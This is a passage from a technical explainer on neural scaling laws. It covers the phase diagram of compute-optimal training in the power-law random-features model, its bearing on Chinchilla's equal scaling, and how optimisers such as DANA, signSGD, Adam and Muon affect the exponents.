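The approximation error and the distorted term have the same origin. Suppose the target is the first input. The obvious way to predict it is to weight each feature by the share of the first input it contains. Because the features also contain all the other inputs, the prediction gives each of the others a small unwanted weight, typically about 1/√N. The unwanted weight on input n adds n^(−q)/N to the loss.

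The model can cancel these unwanted weights by adjusting θ along the flatter modes, but it has only N parameters and there are more than N inputs, so it can correct only roughly the first N. The remaining inputs contribute a total loss of about N^(−q), however long training continues. A model with the N steepest modes would represent this target perfectly.

For a target that uses all the inputs, the deterministic equivalent gives the fraction of each mode's loss that remains after unlimited training without noise:

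$$\frac{1}{1+c\,(N/n)^{2\alpha}}$$

The constant c depends only on α and on M/N. With α = 1 and infinitely many inputs, it is 4/π², or about 0.41. A model with 1,000 parameters then keeps 0.00025% of the loss in the first mode, 2.4% in the 100th, 71% in the 1,000th and 91% in the 2,000th.

These fractions matter little if most of the loss is in late modes. For β = 0.25, this model's approximation error is about 0.00013, six times that of a model with the 1,000 steepest modes, and the ratio stays nearly the same as both models grow. For β = 0.75, the error is about 0.0000062, nearly 500 times that of the model with the steepest modes, and 40% of it is in the first mode. Here the ratio grows with N, because the mixing error falls only as N^(−2α), while the loss beyond mode N falls as N^(−(2α+2β−1)). The two exponents are equal at β = ½.

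In terms of p and q, this threshold is p = q + 1. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan put it at p = 2q + 1, because in their result mode n keeps a fraction (n/N)^(2q) of its loss instead of (n/N)^q. The smaller fraction describes the error that remains after averaging the predictions of many models with different random matrices. A single model also has error from its particular matrix, and in the early modes this is much larger than the averaged models' error. The case with the first input as the target confirms the exponent q for a single model.

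The distorted term is the loss from unwanted weights that the model can correct but has not corrected yet. Summed over all the inputs that the target uses, the unwanted weights add this much loss to mode n:

$$\frac{S}{N}\,n^{-q}, \qquad S = \sum_{j} j^{-2\beta}$$

If β is above ½, S is finite, and the flat modes then hold both their own share of the loss, n^(−p), and the spill-over from the steep modes. SGD reduces both at the same speed, since speed depends only on curvature. The spill-over follows the same law as the aligned term, but with p replaced by q and an extra factor of 1/N, which gives the formula in the table. It falls more slowly with K than the aligned term, so it becomes visible later in training.

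An example with α = 1, β = 0.75, N = 1,000, B = 1 and γ = 0.25 shows the order in which the terms matter. The spill-over exceeds a mode's own loss from about the 53rd mode onwards. With the leading constants from the formulas of Paquette and colleagues, the four terms, in millionths, are roughly:

| Steps K | Aligned | Distorted | SGD noise | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,430 | 230 | 110 | 6.2 |
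| 20,000 | 4.5 | 23 | 0.1 | 6.2 |
| 200,000 | 0.3 | 7.3 | below 0.01 | 6.2 |

At first the loss falls as the two-term law predicts. By 20,000 steps, most of the loss is spill-over, and the curve is much flatter even though the model is still far from its limit. Other values of α and β change which terms are visible, and therefore the best way to split a compute budget.

If β is below ½, the early inputs no longer dominate S. The spill-over from steeper modes into mode n is then only about n/N times the mode's own loss, so it never dominates that loss, and the distorted term vanishes. If α is below ½, most of the spill-over that the model can correct is spread over its many flat modes. Its total is at most a constant times the approximation error, so it needs no separate term.

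### What the theorem covers

In their main theorem, Paquette and colleagues prove that, once γK exceeds some constant, the solution of the deterministic equation lies between two multiples of the four-term sum, with multipliers that do not depend on N. The exponents are therefore exact for that equation, but the constant factors remain undetermined.

The solution requires 2α + 2β > 1, which is the condition p > 1. The learning rate and batch size must be at most half of what stability allows, and α and β must not lie on a boundary between phases, where logarithmic corrections can appear. Another condition, β < 1 + 2α, comes from the method of proof and has no known significance for the model.

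The condition α > ¼ reflects a change in the behavior of the kernel φ, which sums contributions of n^(−4α). For α below ¼, this sum keeps growing with model size because the many flat modes together outweigh the few steep ones. The kernel is then no longer a power law, and the proof fails. Paquette and colleagues expect the loss in this range to follow the approximation error and the aligned term, with no visible noise term, and their simulations support this.

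For α = 0.7 and β = 1.2, the ratio between the four-term sum and the exact numerical solution of the deterministic equation stayed within constant bounds throughout training.

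## What are the phases of compute-optimal training?

With a fixed compute budget, a larger model gets fewer training steps. In the power-law random-features model, this reduces some of the four terms in the loss and increases others, so the best model size depends on which terms are largest. Paquette and colleagues worked this out for each data complexity α and target complexity β, and divided the (α, β) plane into four phases. Phase I has three parts and Phase IV has two, so there are seven regions in total.

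### Trading steps for parameters

Training N parameters for K steps on batches of B examples takes C = NBK operations, again without the factor of 6. If the batch size is fixed, K is proportional to C/N, and doubling the model halves the number of steps. For α above ½, where the learning rate can stay constant as the model grows, putting K = C/N into the four terms gives:

| Term | At fixed compute C | As N grows |
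|---|---|---|
| Approximation error, β below ½ | N^(−(2α+2β−1)) | falls |
| Approximation error, β above ½ | N^(−2α) | falls |
| Distorted features, β above ½ | C^(−1+1/(2α)) × N^(−1/(2α)) | falls |
| Aligned features | (N/C)^((2α+2β−1)/(2α)) | rises |
| SGD noise | (N/C)^(2−1/(2α)) | rises |

Doubling N halves the distorted term, while halving K raises it by a factor of less than two. Doing both therefore reduces the term, which favors the larger model.

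To find the best model size N, Paquette and colleagues replace the sum of the four terms with the largest of them. This changes the loss by at most a factor of four and does not change the exponents. On log-log axes each term is a straight line in N, so the largest of them forms a bent line. Its lowest point is the corner where the largest falling term equals the largest rising one, and this gives the best size.

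Two falling terms and two rising terms make four possible pairs, and these correspond to the four phases, with one exception in Phase IV.

### Phases Ia, II and III

Phase Ia covers α above ½ and β below ½. There is no distorted term here, and the aligned term falls more slowly during training than the noise term. The corner is therefore where the aligned term equals the approximation error:

$$\left(\frac{N}{C}\right)^{\frac{2\alpha+2\beta-1}{2\alpha}} = N^{-(2\alpha+2\beta-1)} \;\Rightarrow\; \frac{N}{C} = N^{-2\alpha} \;\Rightarrow\; N = C^{\frac{1}{2\alpha+1}}$$

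Substituting this N into the approximation error gives a loss of C^(−(2α+2β−1)/(2α+1)). With q = 2α and p = 2α + 2β, both results agree with the two-term law derived earlier for a model that trains the N steepest modes. At the corner, K is N^(2α), the time the model needs to learn all its modes. Capacity is the limit in this phase, so the best use of compute is to train the model until it has learned almost everything it can, and to spend any further compute on a larger model.

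In Phase II, β lies between ½ and α, and distorted features appear. Dividing the distorted term by the approximation error gives

$$\frac{N^{-1}K^{-1+\frac{1}{2\alpha}}}{N^{-2\alpha}} = \left(\frac{N^{2\alpha}}{K}\right)^{1-\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

This ratio is above 1 until K reaches N^(2α), so the approximation error does not matter before the very end of training. The corner is now where the aligned term equals the distorted one:

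$$K^{-1-\frac{\beta}{\alpha}+\frac{1}{2\alpha}} = N^{-1}K^{-1+\frac{1}{2\alpha}} \;\Rightarrow\; N = K^{\beta/\alpha}$$

Combined with NK = C, this gives N = C^(β/(α+β)) and a loss of C^(−(2α+2β−1)/(2(α+β))).

One should stop a Phase II run early, at the point where the distorted features start to dominate. The loss would keep falling if the run went on, but a larger model would use the same operations better. Here are the terms for α = 1, β = 0.7 and a budget of NK = 100 million, with γ = 0.25 and B = 1. The losses, in millionths, are rough values calculated from the formulas of Paquette and colleagues:

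| N | K | Approximation error | Distorted | Aligned | SGD noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 333,000 | 76.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | below 0.1 | 77.6 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 7.2 | 9.3 | 1.1 | below 0.1 | 17.5 |
| 3,000 | 33,000 | 0.8 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 11.6 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 16.7 | 0.3 | 21.0 |

The smallest model nearly finishes training, but its approximation error makes it the worst of the four. The 3,000-parameter model is the best, although it trains for only 33,000 of the roughly 36 million steps it would need to reach its limit.

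Phase III begins where β exceeds α, with α still above ½. The aligned term now falls faster than the noise term, so noise is what remains after an initial period. Setting it equal to the distorted term gives

$$K^{-2+\frac{1}{2\alpha}} = N^{-1}K^{-1+\frac{1}{2\alpha}} \;\Rightarrow\; N = K = C^{1/2}$$

The loss scales as C^(−1+1/(4α)). Training stops early for the same reason as in Phase II, but SGD noise slows it before then.

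### One spectrum, three targets

With α = 1, changing only the target is enough to move through all three of these phases:

| β | Phase | Best N | Best K | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Ia | C^0.33 | C^0.67 | C^−0.53 |
| 0.7 | II | C^0.41 | C^0.59 | C^−0.71 |
| 1.5 | III | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | C^−0.75 |

If compute increases a thousandfold, the model for the first target should be 10 times larger and train for 100 times as many steps, which reduces the loss by a factor of 40. For the second target, the model should be 17 times larger and train for 58 times as many steps, which reduces the loss by a factor of about 130. For the third, model size and steps should both increase 32-fold, which reduces the loss by a factor of about 180.

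A larger β means the target relies more on the early inputs, which are the easiest to learn. The loss exponent improves from 0.53 at β = 0.3 to 0.67 at β = 0.5 and 0.75 at β = 1, and then stops improving. In Phase III, β does not appear in the exponent.

This happens because noise from the first steps of SGD puts errors into all the modes, even those that hardly matter for the target. The effect of this noise decays like the loss of a target with p = 2q. The real target reaches p = 2q at β = α, and for easier targets, most of training goes into correcting the noise. If exact gradients took no extra compute, the target with β = 1.5 would still follow the Phase II formulas, with N growing as C^0.6 and the loss falling as C^(−0.8).

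Outside Phase Ia, the two-term law predicts too low a loss. For β = 0.7 it predicts C^(−0.8) instead of C^(−0.71), and for β = 1.5 it predicts C^(−1.33) instead of C^(−0.75). The model size it gives, C^0.33, is also too small in both cases. A model of that size would reach a loss of C^(−0.67), because it would train through the long stretch in which distorted features dominate. The ratio of this loss to the optimal loss grows slowly. For β = 1.5, it would be about three after a millionfold increase in compute, ignoring constants.

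### Below α = ½

Paquette and colleagues call α = ½ the high-dimensional line. Below it, the learning rate has to shrink as N^(2α−1) to keep SGD stable. Learning all the modes requires γK to reach about N^(2α). With the smaller learning rate, this takes

$$K \approx \frac{N^{2\alpha}}{N^{2\alpha-1}} = N$$

steps, whatever the value of α.

In Phase Ib, β is also below ½, but training otherwise works as in Phase Ia. The model trains to its limit, which takes about N steps, so N grows as C^0.5. The opening example, with a budget of 10 million operations and α = β = 0.4, is in this phase. Its best model had about 6,400 parameters, which leaves about 1,600 steps.

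When β is above ½, noise matters again. By the time the model reaches its limit, the noise term is of order N^(−2α), and the aligned term is smaller, of order N^(−(2α+2β−1)). The distorted term is negligible on this side of the line, so in Phase IVa the noise term falls to the level of the approximation error at the end of training, after about N steps. N again grows as C^0.5, and the loss falls as C^(−α).

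Phase IVb is the exception to the pairing of rising and falling terms. With the shrinking learning rate included, the noise term at fixed compute is proportional to

$$N^{(4\alpha-2\alpha^2-1)/\alpha}$$

This exponent is positive when α is above 1 − 1/√2 (about 0.293) and negative when α is below it. A larger model has fewer steps to correct the noise, but its lower learning rate also produces less noise, and this second effect is stronger when α is below 0.293. Enlarging the model then helps until the aligned term is as large as the noise term. The best model is larger than in Phase IVa, and its training stops before the limit.

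At the boundary between phases IVa and IVb, the best model size N jumps. For β = 1, it goes from C^0.5 to C^0.63, although the loss exponent changes continuously. The noise term is flat in N at the boundary, so all sizes between these two give about the same loss.

Phase Ic covers α below ¼ and β above ½, where the proof does not apply. If noise is negligible there, as Paquette and colleagues expect, the aligned term meets the approximation error.

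### The whole map

In this table, "capacity" means approximation error, "aligned" and "distorted" mean aligned and distorted features, and "noise" means SGD noise. The best size is where the two terms in the fourth column are equal.

| Region | Boundaries | Terms in the loss | Equal at the best size | Exponent of N | Loss falls as C to the minus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | α > ½, β < ½ | aligned, capacity | aligned, capacity | 1/(2α+1) | (2α+2β−1)/(2α+1) |
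| Ib | α < ½, β < ½, α+β > ½ | aligned, capacity | aligned, capacity | ½ | α+β−½ |
| Ic | α < ¼, β > ½ | aligned, capacity | aligned, capacity | (2α+2β−1)/(2(3α+2β−2αβ−1)) | α(2α+2β−1)/(3α+2β−2αβ−1) |
| II | ½ < β < α | aligned, distorted, capacity | aligned, distorted | β/(α+β) | (2α+2β−1)/(2(α+β)) |
| III | ½ < α < β | noise, distorted, capacity | noise, distorted | ½ | 1−1/(4α) |
| IVa | 0.293 < α < ½, β > ½ | aligned, noise, capacity | noise, capacity | ½ | α |
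| IVb | ¼ < α < 0.293, β > ½ | aligned, noise, capacity | aligned, noise | (β−α)/(2β−α−2αβ) | (1−2α)(2α+2β−1)/(2(2β−α−2αβ)) |

Capacity limits training in Phase I, and distorted features limit it in Phase II. In Phase III, distorted features still limit training, and SGD noise slows it further. In Phase IV, SGD noise and capacity both limit training. Compute-optimal training runs to the limit in Phases Ia, Ib, Ic and IVa, and stops early in Phases II, III and IVb.

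Five regions meet at α = β = ½, where all four terms interact. Paquette and colleagues leave the behaviour at this point open.

The exponents for N fall in a narrow range and never exceed 0.71. The best size grows more slowly than the number of steps in Phases Ia and II, and faster in Phases Ic and IVb. No phase in the diagram gives the C^0.73 that Kaplan's group recommended for language models. That exponent would require a q of about 0.37 at a constant learning rate, but with small batches the learning rate could not stay constant at that q, and the exponent would become 0.5 in Phase Ib.

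There is no power law below the line α + β = ½. This region corresponds to a source exponent p below 1, where late inputs account for most of the loss. The number of inputs, M, grows in proportion to N here. Suppose M is 4N and p is 0.5. The N steepest modes then contain only half of the initial loss, and the other half remains whether N is a thousand or a billion. Paquette and colleagues point out that this result depends on assuming that the inputs outnumber the parameters, and that relaxing this assumption might be interesting in more realistic models.

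### Batch size and learning rate when only compute counts

All these results use a fixed batch size, and the choice turns out not to matter much. The three terms that depend on K do so through the product (γ/B) × BK. Since BK = C/N, this equals

$$\frac{\gamma}{B}\cdot\frac{C}{N}$$

The noise term has one more factor of γ/B, and the batch size appears only in this ratio. Two runs with the same ratio, model and budget therefore have the same loss up to constant factors.

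Larger batches do not allow a higher γ/B either. For α = 1, training is stable up to a γ/B of about 0.61 with a batch size of one, but only about 0.17 with a batch size of ten. A batch size of one is therefore at least as good as any other.

This holds only if an operation counts the same toward the budget whether it runs in parallel or in sequence. A budget that also counts time would favour larger batches, as earlier sections showed. Below the high-dimensional line, the batch can grow to about N^(1−2α) without extra compute. The ratio γ/B has to shrink as the model grows, so the usual limit on γ doesn't matter until the batch reaches that size. For α = 0.4 and a million parameters, that is a batch of roughly 16, ignoring constants.

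In Phases I, II and III, the best learning rate γ is the largest stable one. The aligned and distorted terms fall when γ rises, and so does the noise term if α is above ½. In Phases Ib and Ic, the noise term would rise, but it is too small to matter.

In Phase IV it does matter. Raising γ there speeds up learning but increases the noise, so the best value lies below the stability limit and moves further below it as compute grows. At the optimum, the aligned term, the noise term and the approximation error are all equal. With q = 2α and p = 2α + 2β, this gives

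$$N \propto C^{\frac{p-1}{p-1+q(p-q)}}, \qquad L \propto C^{-\frac{q(p-1)}{p-1+q(p-q)}}$$

and the distinction between IVa and IVb disappears. For α = 0.4 and β = 1, the tuned learning rate falls as about C^(−0.28), compared with C^(−0.10) for the largest stable one. The gain is modest: the loss exponent improves from 0.40 to 0.42, and the exponent of N rises from 0.50 to 0.53.

SGD noise shapes Phases III and IV, so Paquette and colleagues suggested that another algorithm could change the exponents in those phases. Kim and colleagues have since found that signSGD, which uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, gives steeper compute-optimal curves for some α and β. *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (2025) also aims for steeper curves, using momentum.

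### Do simulations show these exponents?

Paquette and colleagues trained models with 200 to 12,800 parameters at 32 combinations of α and β. They estimated the exponents with two of the methods that Hoffmann's group had used on language models. The first method finds the model size with the lowest loss at each of a series of compute budgets and fits a power law to those sizes. The second fits a parabola to loss against model size at each budget and uses the size at the parabola's lowest point, which may not be one of the sizes they trained.

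At α = β = 0.7, on the boundary between Phases II and III, the measured loss exponent was 0.648, and the theory predicts 0.643. The exponent of N was 0.508 with the first method and 0.525 with the second, and the theory predicts 0.5. Across the phase diagram, the loss exponents generally agreed well with theory. The exponents of N agreed less well, and the two methods sometimes gave different values.

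The size exponent is harder to measure because the loss is nearly flat around the best size, so a small error in the loss can shift the apparent optimum a lot. The measured exponent also depends on which budgets are included in the fit. At α = 0.5 and β = 0.7, where the predicted exponent is again 0.5, the first method gave 0.51 for budgets from 1 million to 100 million operations and 0.58 for budgets from 2 million to 50 million.

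A second difficulty is that the measured exponents change with the compute budget. The theory describes the limit of large models, and smaller ones can be far from it. Paquette and colleagues solved the deterministic equation, which removes the randomness of SGD, for a dense series of model sizes. They then measured the exponents in a window that they moved from small budgets to large ones. The exponent of N rose from 0.450 to 0.575, while the loss exponent fell from 0.440 to 0.413. A single fit to the whole range gave 0.52 for N and 0.42 for the loss. That fit doesn't show that the best size grew more slowly than the number of steps at small budgets and faster at large ones.

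Part of the drift comes from terms that become dominant only late in training. In Phase III, the noise term starts out smaller than the aligned term but falls more slowly. For α = 1, β = 1.2 and γ = 0.25, the leading constants suggest that the noise term becomes the larger of the two after roughly 2,300 steps. Experiments with shorter runs would show the Phase II exponents, about 0.55 for N and 0.77 for the loss, instead of the Phase III exponents, 0.5 and 0.75. For β = 1.1, the change would take around two million steps, though the exponents of the two phases are closer together there.

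The drift is worst in Phase IV, where Paquette and colleagues could not run models large enough for the measured exponents to match the theory. Near the boundary between IVa and IVb, the noise term barely depends on model size. At α = 0.3, making the model ten times larger with the same compute increases the noise term by only about 17%. The competing terms therefore separate in size very slowly as the compute budget grows.

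Paquette and colleagues estimate that models with 1,000 parameters are enough to give the loss exponents to within 0.05 in every phase. But even with a full day of computing on an A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, the exponents were still changing. Paquette and colleagues see this as a possible warning for scaling laws measured on real networks, which usually have no theory to show where the exponents will settle.

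### Does this explain Chinchilla's equal scaling?

The compute-optimal model size grows as C^0.5 in Phases Ib, III and IVa, which together cover a large part of the phase diagram. Paquette and colleagues suggest that this may be a universal law and write that it "verifies theoretically the Chinchilla scaling". Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated this exponent for language models in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46.

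The square root has two causes in the model. In Phases Ib and IVa, it comes from the learning rate, which has to fall with model size at a rate that makes training to the limit take about N steps. In Phase III, the distorted term divided by the noise term is exactly K/N, so the two terms are equal at K = N for every α and β. The agreement between the phases is therefore partly a coincidence. In Phase IVa, the square root also depends on using the largest stable learning rate, since the tuned rate gives a different exponent.

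The Chinchilla formula also leads to equal scaling, but for a different reason. Nothing forces its two fitted exponents to match, but both happen to be close to 0.35, the value that *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* uses. In the random-features model, size and steps can grow equally over a whole region without such a match.

With the corrected constants for the Chinchilla formula, the reducible loss falls as about C^(−0.18). The loss exponent is always above 0.5 in Phase III and at least 0.29 in Phase IVa. Only Phase Ib allows a value as low as 0.18, when α + β is about 0.68. If one of the three regions accounts for equal scaling in language models, it is therefore Phase Ib, where neither SGD noise nor distorted features play a role. Matching two exponents is not enough to show that language models belong there, and doing so would require measuring their α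 and β.

It is also uncertain that the exponent for language models is exactly 0.5. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight curvature in their own results, with the best size growing more slowly at larger budgets, which is the kind of drift that the simulations show. A newer study points the other way. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, used two sets of training runs, one of which has 404 combinations of model size and data, with models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters. The Chinchilla formula made its largest errors where size and data were most out of balance. They therefore raised the sum of its size and data terms to a fitted power:

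$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A_N}{N^{a}} + \frac{A_D}{D^{b}}\right)^{k}$$

The best ratio of tokens to parameters then falls roughly as C^(−0.14), so the best model size grows as about C^0.57. In the random-features model, the exponent for model size exceeds 0.5 in Phases Ic and IVb, or in Phase IV with a tuned learning rate, but such a small difference from 0.5 could also be drift.

The same runs offer some evidence about distorted features. Videau and colleagues estimated that the benefit of a larger model mostly increases with the amount of data, meaning that growing both together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. The distorted term, N^(−1)K^(−1+1/(2α)), has the opposite property, because increasing either N or K leaves less of the term for the other to reduce. A simple model that trains its N steepest modes shows the measured pattern, because extra modes help only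 if training lasts long enough to learn them.

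## Do the exponents change with another optimiser or with repeated data?

The exponents in the phase diagram apply to plain SGD without repeated examples. Language models train with momentum and adaptive step sizes, and some now train on the same text several times.

### Shifting a loss curve or tilting it

A better training method can lower the loss by the same factor at every compute budget, or it can make the loss fall faster as compute grows. If the reducible loss falls with compute C as C^(−0.18), as in the corrected Chinchilla formula, a thousandfold increase in compute cuts it to 29% of its original value.

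An optimiser that cuts the compute needed for the same result by a factor of 1.4 lowers this loss by 6% at every budget. Another optimiser might start at the same loss as the old one but raise the exponent to 0.20. After a thousandfold increase in compute, its loss would be 13% lower than the old optimiser's, and the old optimiser would need 2.2 times the compute to match it. After a millionfold increase, the old optimiser would need 4.6 times the compute.

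The steeper curve overtakes the constant gain only after compute has grown about 21-fold, so the two are easy to confuse in experiments that cover a small range of budgets.

### Why ordinary momentum keeps the exponents

When the learning rate is small, momentum acts like plain SGD with a higher learning rate. A momentum factor of 0.9, which gives a memory of about ten steps, replaces γK with 10γK in the loss formula. This shifts the loss curve sideways without changing its slope.

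*Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* proves that, for small batches in the random-features model, momentum with any fixed factor has the same exponent as SGD. *SGD with memory* (2024) finds the same for heavy-ball momentum with constant settings on power-law quadratics.

A longer run reaches flatter modes, so momentum can keep helping only if its memory grows too. In Nesterov's 1983 accelerated method, the memory always covers a fixed fraction of the steps so far. The method converges faster than gradient descent when gradients are exact, but it diverges with small batches because noise from more and more steps accumulates in its sum of past gradients.

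### Momentum with a growing memory

The method in *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD*, called DANA, keeps the growing memory but damps its effect. For a batch size of one, the update is

$$y_k = \left(1-\frac{\delta}{1+k}\right) y_{k-1} + g_k, \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \gamma\, g_k - \gamma_{\text{m}}(k)\, y_k$$

The sum y covers about the last k/δ steps, which is an eighth of the run so far for the recommended δ = 8. The plain gradient keeps its own learning rate γ, and the momentum gets a separate one, γ_m. There are two main ways to set it:

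- DANA-constant uses γ_m proportional to γ/N, where N is the number of parameters.
- DANA-decaying uses γ_m proportional to γ(1+k)^(−1/q), where q = 2α is the capacity exponent.

After k steps, training has learned only about k^(1/q) modes, so the second rule uses this number in place of N. DANA-constant damps the momentum as if all N modes were already active, so the momentum has no visible effect during the first N steps.

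The loss keeps its four terms under both rules, but a faster clock replaces γK. Up to constants, the clock reads

$$\gamma K + \left(\sum_{k<K}\sqrt{\gamma_{\text{m}}(k)}\right)^{2}$$

For DANA-constant, the second part is K²/N, which exceeds the first after about N steps. For DANA-decaying, the second part is K^(2−1/q), so every exponent of K in the loss is multiplied by 2 − 1/q. With α = 1, that factor is 1.5. Ignoring constants, a model with 1,000 parameters then needs a million steps to reach its limit with SGD, 32,000 with DANA-constant and 10,000 with DANA-decaying.

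The factor falls to 1 at α = ½, and below that DANA does no better than SGD. Whether any algorithm can improve the exponents there is an open question.

Above the line, changing the optimiser seems to raise the exponent by at most a factor of 2. Yarotsky (2025), in *Corner Gradient Descent*, showed that SGD with unlimited memory can raise it by up to that factor on power-law quadratics. More acceleration also amplifies the sampling noise, so the best factor is usually lower. Yarotsky tried finite-memory versions on a synthetic problem and on MNIST.

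DANA-decaying also changes the best split of compute between model size and training steps. For α = 1 and β = 0.7, the best model size grows as C^0.51 with DANA-decaying instead of C^0.41 with SGD, and the loss falls as C^(−0.88) instead of C^(−0.71). A thousandfold increase in compute then reduces the loss by a factor of about 430 instead of 130. If α is above about 1.31 and β is above ½, the best stopping point also changes. SGD should stop early, when distorted features start to dominate, but DANA-decaying gets through that stage fast enough that training to the limit is worthwhile.

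The proof uses a simplified set of differential equations and the deterministic replacement for the random matrix. It covers damping exponents strictly between 1/q and 1, so it does not cover the best setting, 1/q. Simulations at that setting were stable. Across 84 combinations of α and β, with models of up to 12,800 parameters, the simulated loss curves agreed closely with the equations. In a series with β = 0.7, the compute-optimal loss exponents were within 0.09 of the prediction.

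The first test on networks used two-layer LSTMs, an older type of language model, trained on web text. Their q is unknown, so the test covered a range of damping exponents κ in γ_m ∝ (1+k)^(−κ). Training diverged for κ below 0.6, the loss exponent was better than SGD's from 0.6 to 0.9, and it matched SGD's from 1.0 upwards. The theory predicts this order. The best κ was near 0.7, so q is about 1.4 if κ = 1/q holds for these networks.

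### Growing memory in transformers

Plain SGD is a weak baseline for language models. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues therefore combined the damped momentum with Adam's per-parameter rescaling in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026). They compared the resulting optimiser, ADANA, with AdamW, which is Adam plus a weight decay that slowly shrinks the parameters. The transformers had 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

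With κ = 0.85, AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much compute to reach the same loss, and the advantage over AdamW grew with model size. About 10 percentage points of this advantage came from decreasing the weight decay during training, which also helped AdamW. With κ of 0.8 or less, the advantage shrank as models grew, and at κ = 1 it was roughly what decreasing the weight decay provides on its own.

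A better exponent would produce an advantage that grows with scale, but it is harder to say whether this advantage has the cause that the theory gives. A κ of 0.85 would mean a q of about 1.18, but the refitted Chinchilla formula corresponds to q ≈ 0.95, where DANA should bring no gain. Also, κ = 0.75 beat 0.85 with 256 sequences per batch instead of 32, so the best κ depends on the batch size and cannot be a property of the data alone.

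Ferbach and colleagues call the role of κ in language models an open problem. They suggest a link to how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context grows, which follows a power law with a similar exponent. However, they find this link hard to reconcile with the random-features explanation.

### Updates that keep only the sign

SignSGD replaces every entry of the gradient by +1 or −1, so each parameter moves the same distance γ at every step. Theorists use it as a simple stand-in for Adam. Kim and colleagues derived its loss in the random-features model, again with four terms. For α above ½ and β between ½ and α + ½, they compare with SGD's as follows, where x = (p−1)/q:

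| Term | SGD | SignSGD |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | N^(−q) | N^(−q) |
| Aligned features | (γK)^(−x) | (√N γK)^(−2x/(2−x)) |
| Distorted features | N^(−1) (γK)^(−(q−1)/q) | N^(−(3q−1)/(q+1)) (γK)^(−2(q−1)/(q+1)) |
| Noise | γ (γK)^(−(2q−1)/q) | γ² N |

Under signSGD, the aligned and distorted terms fall faster with K than under SGD. SGD's steps shrink with the gradient, whose typical size is proportional to √L. SignSGD's steps stay the same size, so its effective learning rate is γ/√L, which rises as the loss falls. This changes an exponent x to 2x/(2−x), so 0.8 becomes 1.33.

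Because its step size is fixed, signSGD's noise also stays the same size however long it runs, and only lowering γ reduces it. SGD's noise shrinks with the loss in this model, because the targets contain no label noise.

At the best constant γ, these two effects cancel. The noise term equals the final loss, so γ²N ≈ L and the relative learning rate γ/√L is about 1/√N. Each feature has a variance of about 1/N, so ignoring the scale of the features speeds up training by a factor of √N. Training therefore advances at the same rate as SGD with a constant learning rate, and in Phases I and II the compute-optimal exponents are exactly the same as SGD's.

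Phase III is different because the noise term that slows SGD there comes from the first steps, when the loss is large. SignSGD's first steps are no noisier than its later ones, so this term disappears. For β up to α + ½, SignSGD has the exponents that SGD would have if exact gradients took no more compute than stochastic ones.

For α = 1, the loss falls as compute to the minus:

| β | SGD | SignSGD | DANA-decaying |
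|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (Phase Ia) | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 (Phase II) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 1.5 (Phase III) | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

In the last row, signSGD's best model size grows as C^0.6 instead of C^0.5. SignSGD also improves the exponent in most of Phase IV, for example from 0.42 to 0.50 at α = 0.4 and β = 1, even compared with SGD with a tuned learning rate. It doesn't improve the exponent where α is between ¼ and ⅓ and β is large. Learning-rate decay lowers signSGD's noise further and improves its exponent in part of Phase Ia.

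Kim and colleagues confirmed these exponents in simulations. They conjecture that Adam follows the same law if it averages squared gradients over a long enough time. A heuristic calculation and simulations of Adam in the same model support the conjecture.

Sign-based updates help only in some cases, even without noise. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, studied a linear model that predicts each word from the one before. They assumed that word frequencies follow a power law and derived closed-form loss curves for exact gradients. Sign descent scales better with vocabulary size than gradient descent if the frequency exponent is at most 1, which includes Zipf's law for natural language, and worse if the exponent is larger.

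### Does Muon have a better exponent than Adam?

Muon, a newer optimiser for language models, changes the update of each weight matrix so that all its singular values are about equal and no direction gets a much larger step than the others. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) proves that this can change an exponent. In a model that memorises associations whose frequencies follow a power law with exponent f, gradient descent cannot reduce the loss faster than about K^(−(1−1/f)), while Muon achieves K^(−2), up to logarithmic factors.

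Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, looked for a similar effect in simulated random-features regression. At q = 2, the loss fell with the number of features N with an exponent of 0.12 for gradient descent, 0.16 for a simplified AdamW and 0.31 for a simplified Muon. They conclude that the optimiser changes the exponent for model size.

A simpler explanation is that their experiment probably measured optimisation speed, since the approximation error is the same for every optimiser that converges. Gradient descent ran for 2,000 steps at every model size, which is enough to learn roughly the first 80 modes at q = 2 and their learning rate. The models in the fit had 200 to 5,000 features, so training stopped before using most of their capacity. More features help little when training stops this early, whatever exponent the model would show after longer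 training.

A theoretical result also supports equal exponents. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) studies a single softmax layer, which turns a network's outputs into probabilities, trained on data without any power law. The loss still falls as a power law. The exponent during training depends on the optimiser, but with the best settings for each amount of data, the loss falls as the inverse cube root of the amount of data for all of the optimisers.

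*Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It reports more than 250 runs training language models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with AdamW, Muon and three other recent optimisers, on 30 to 200 tokens per parameter. Fitting the Chinchilla formula separately to each optimiser gave a data exponent of 0.38 for AdamW and only 0.27 for Muon, although Muon used data better. These exponents are unreliable because changing the exponent can almost entirely compensate for changing the constant in front of it. Leaving out a single run was enough to shift both.

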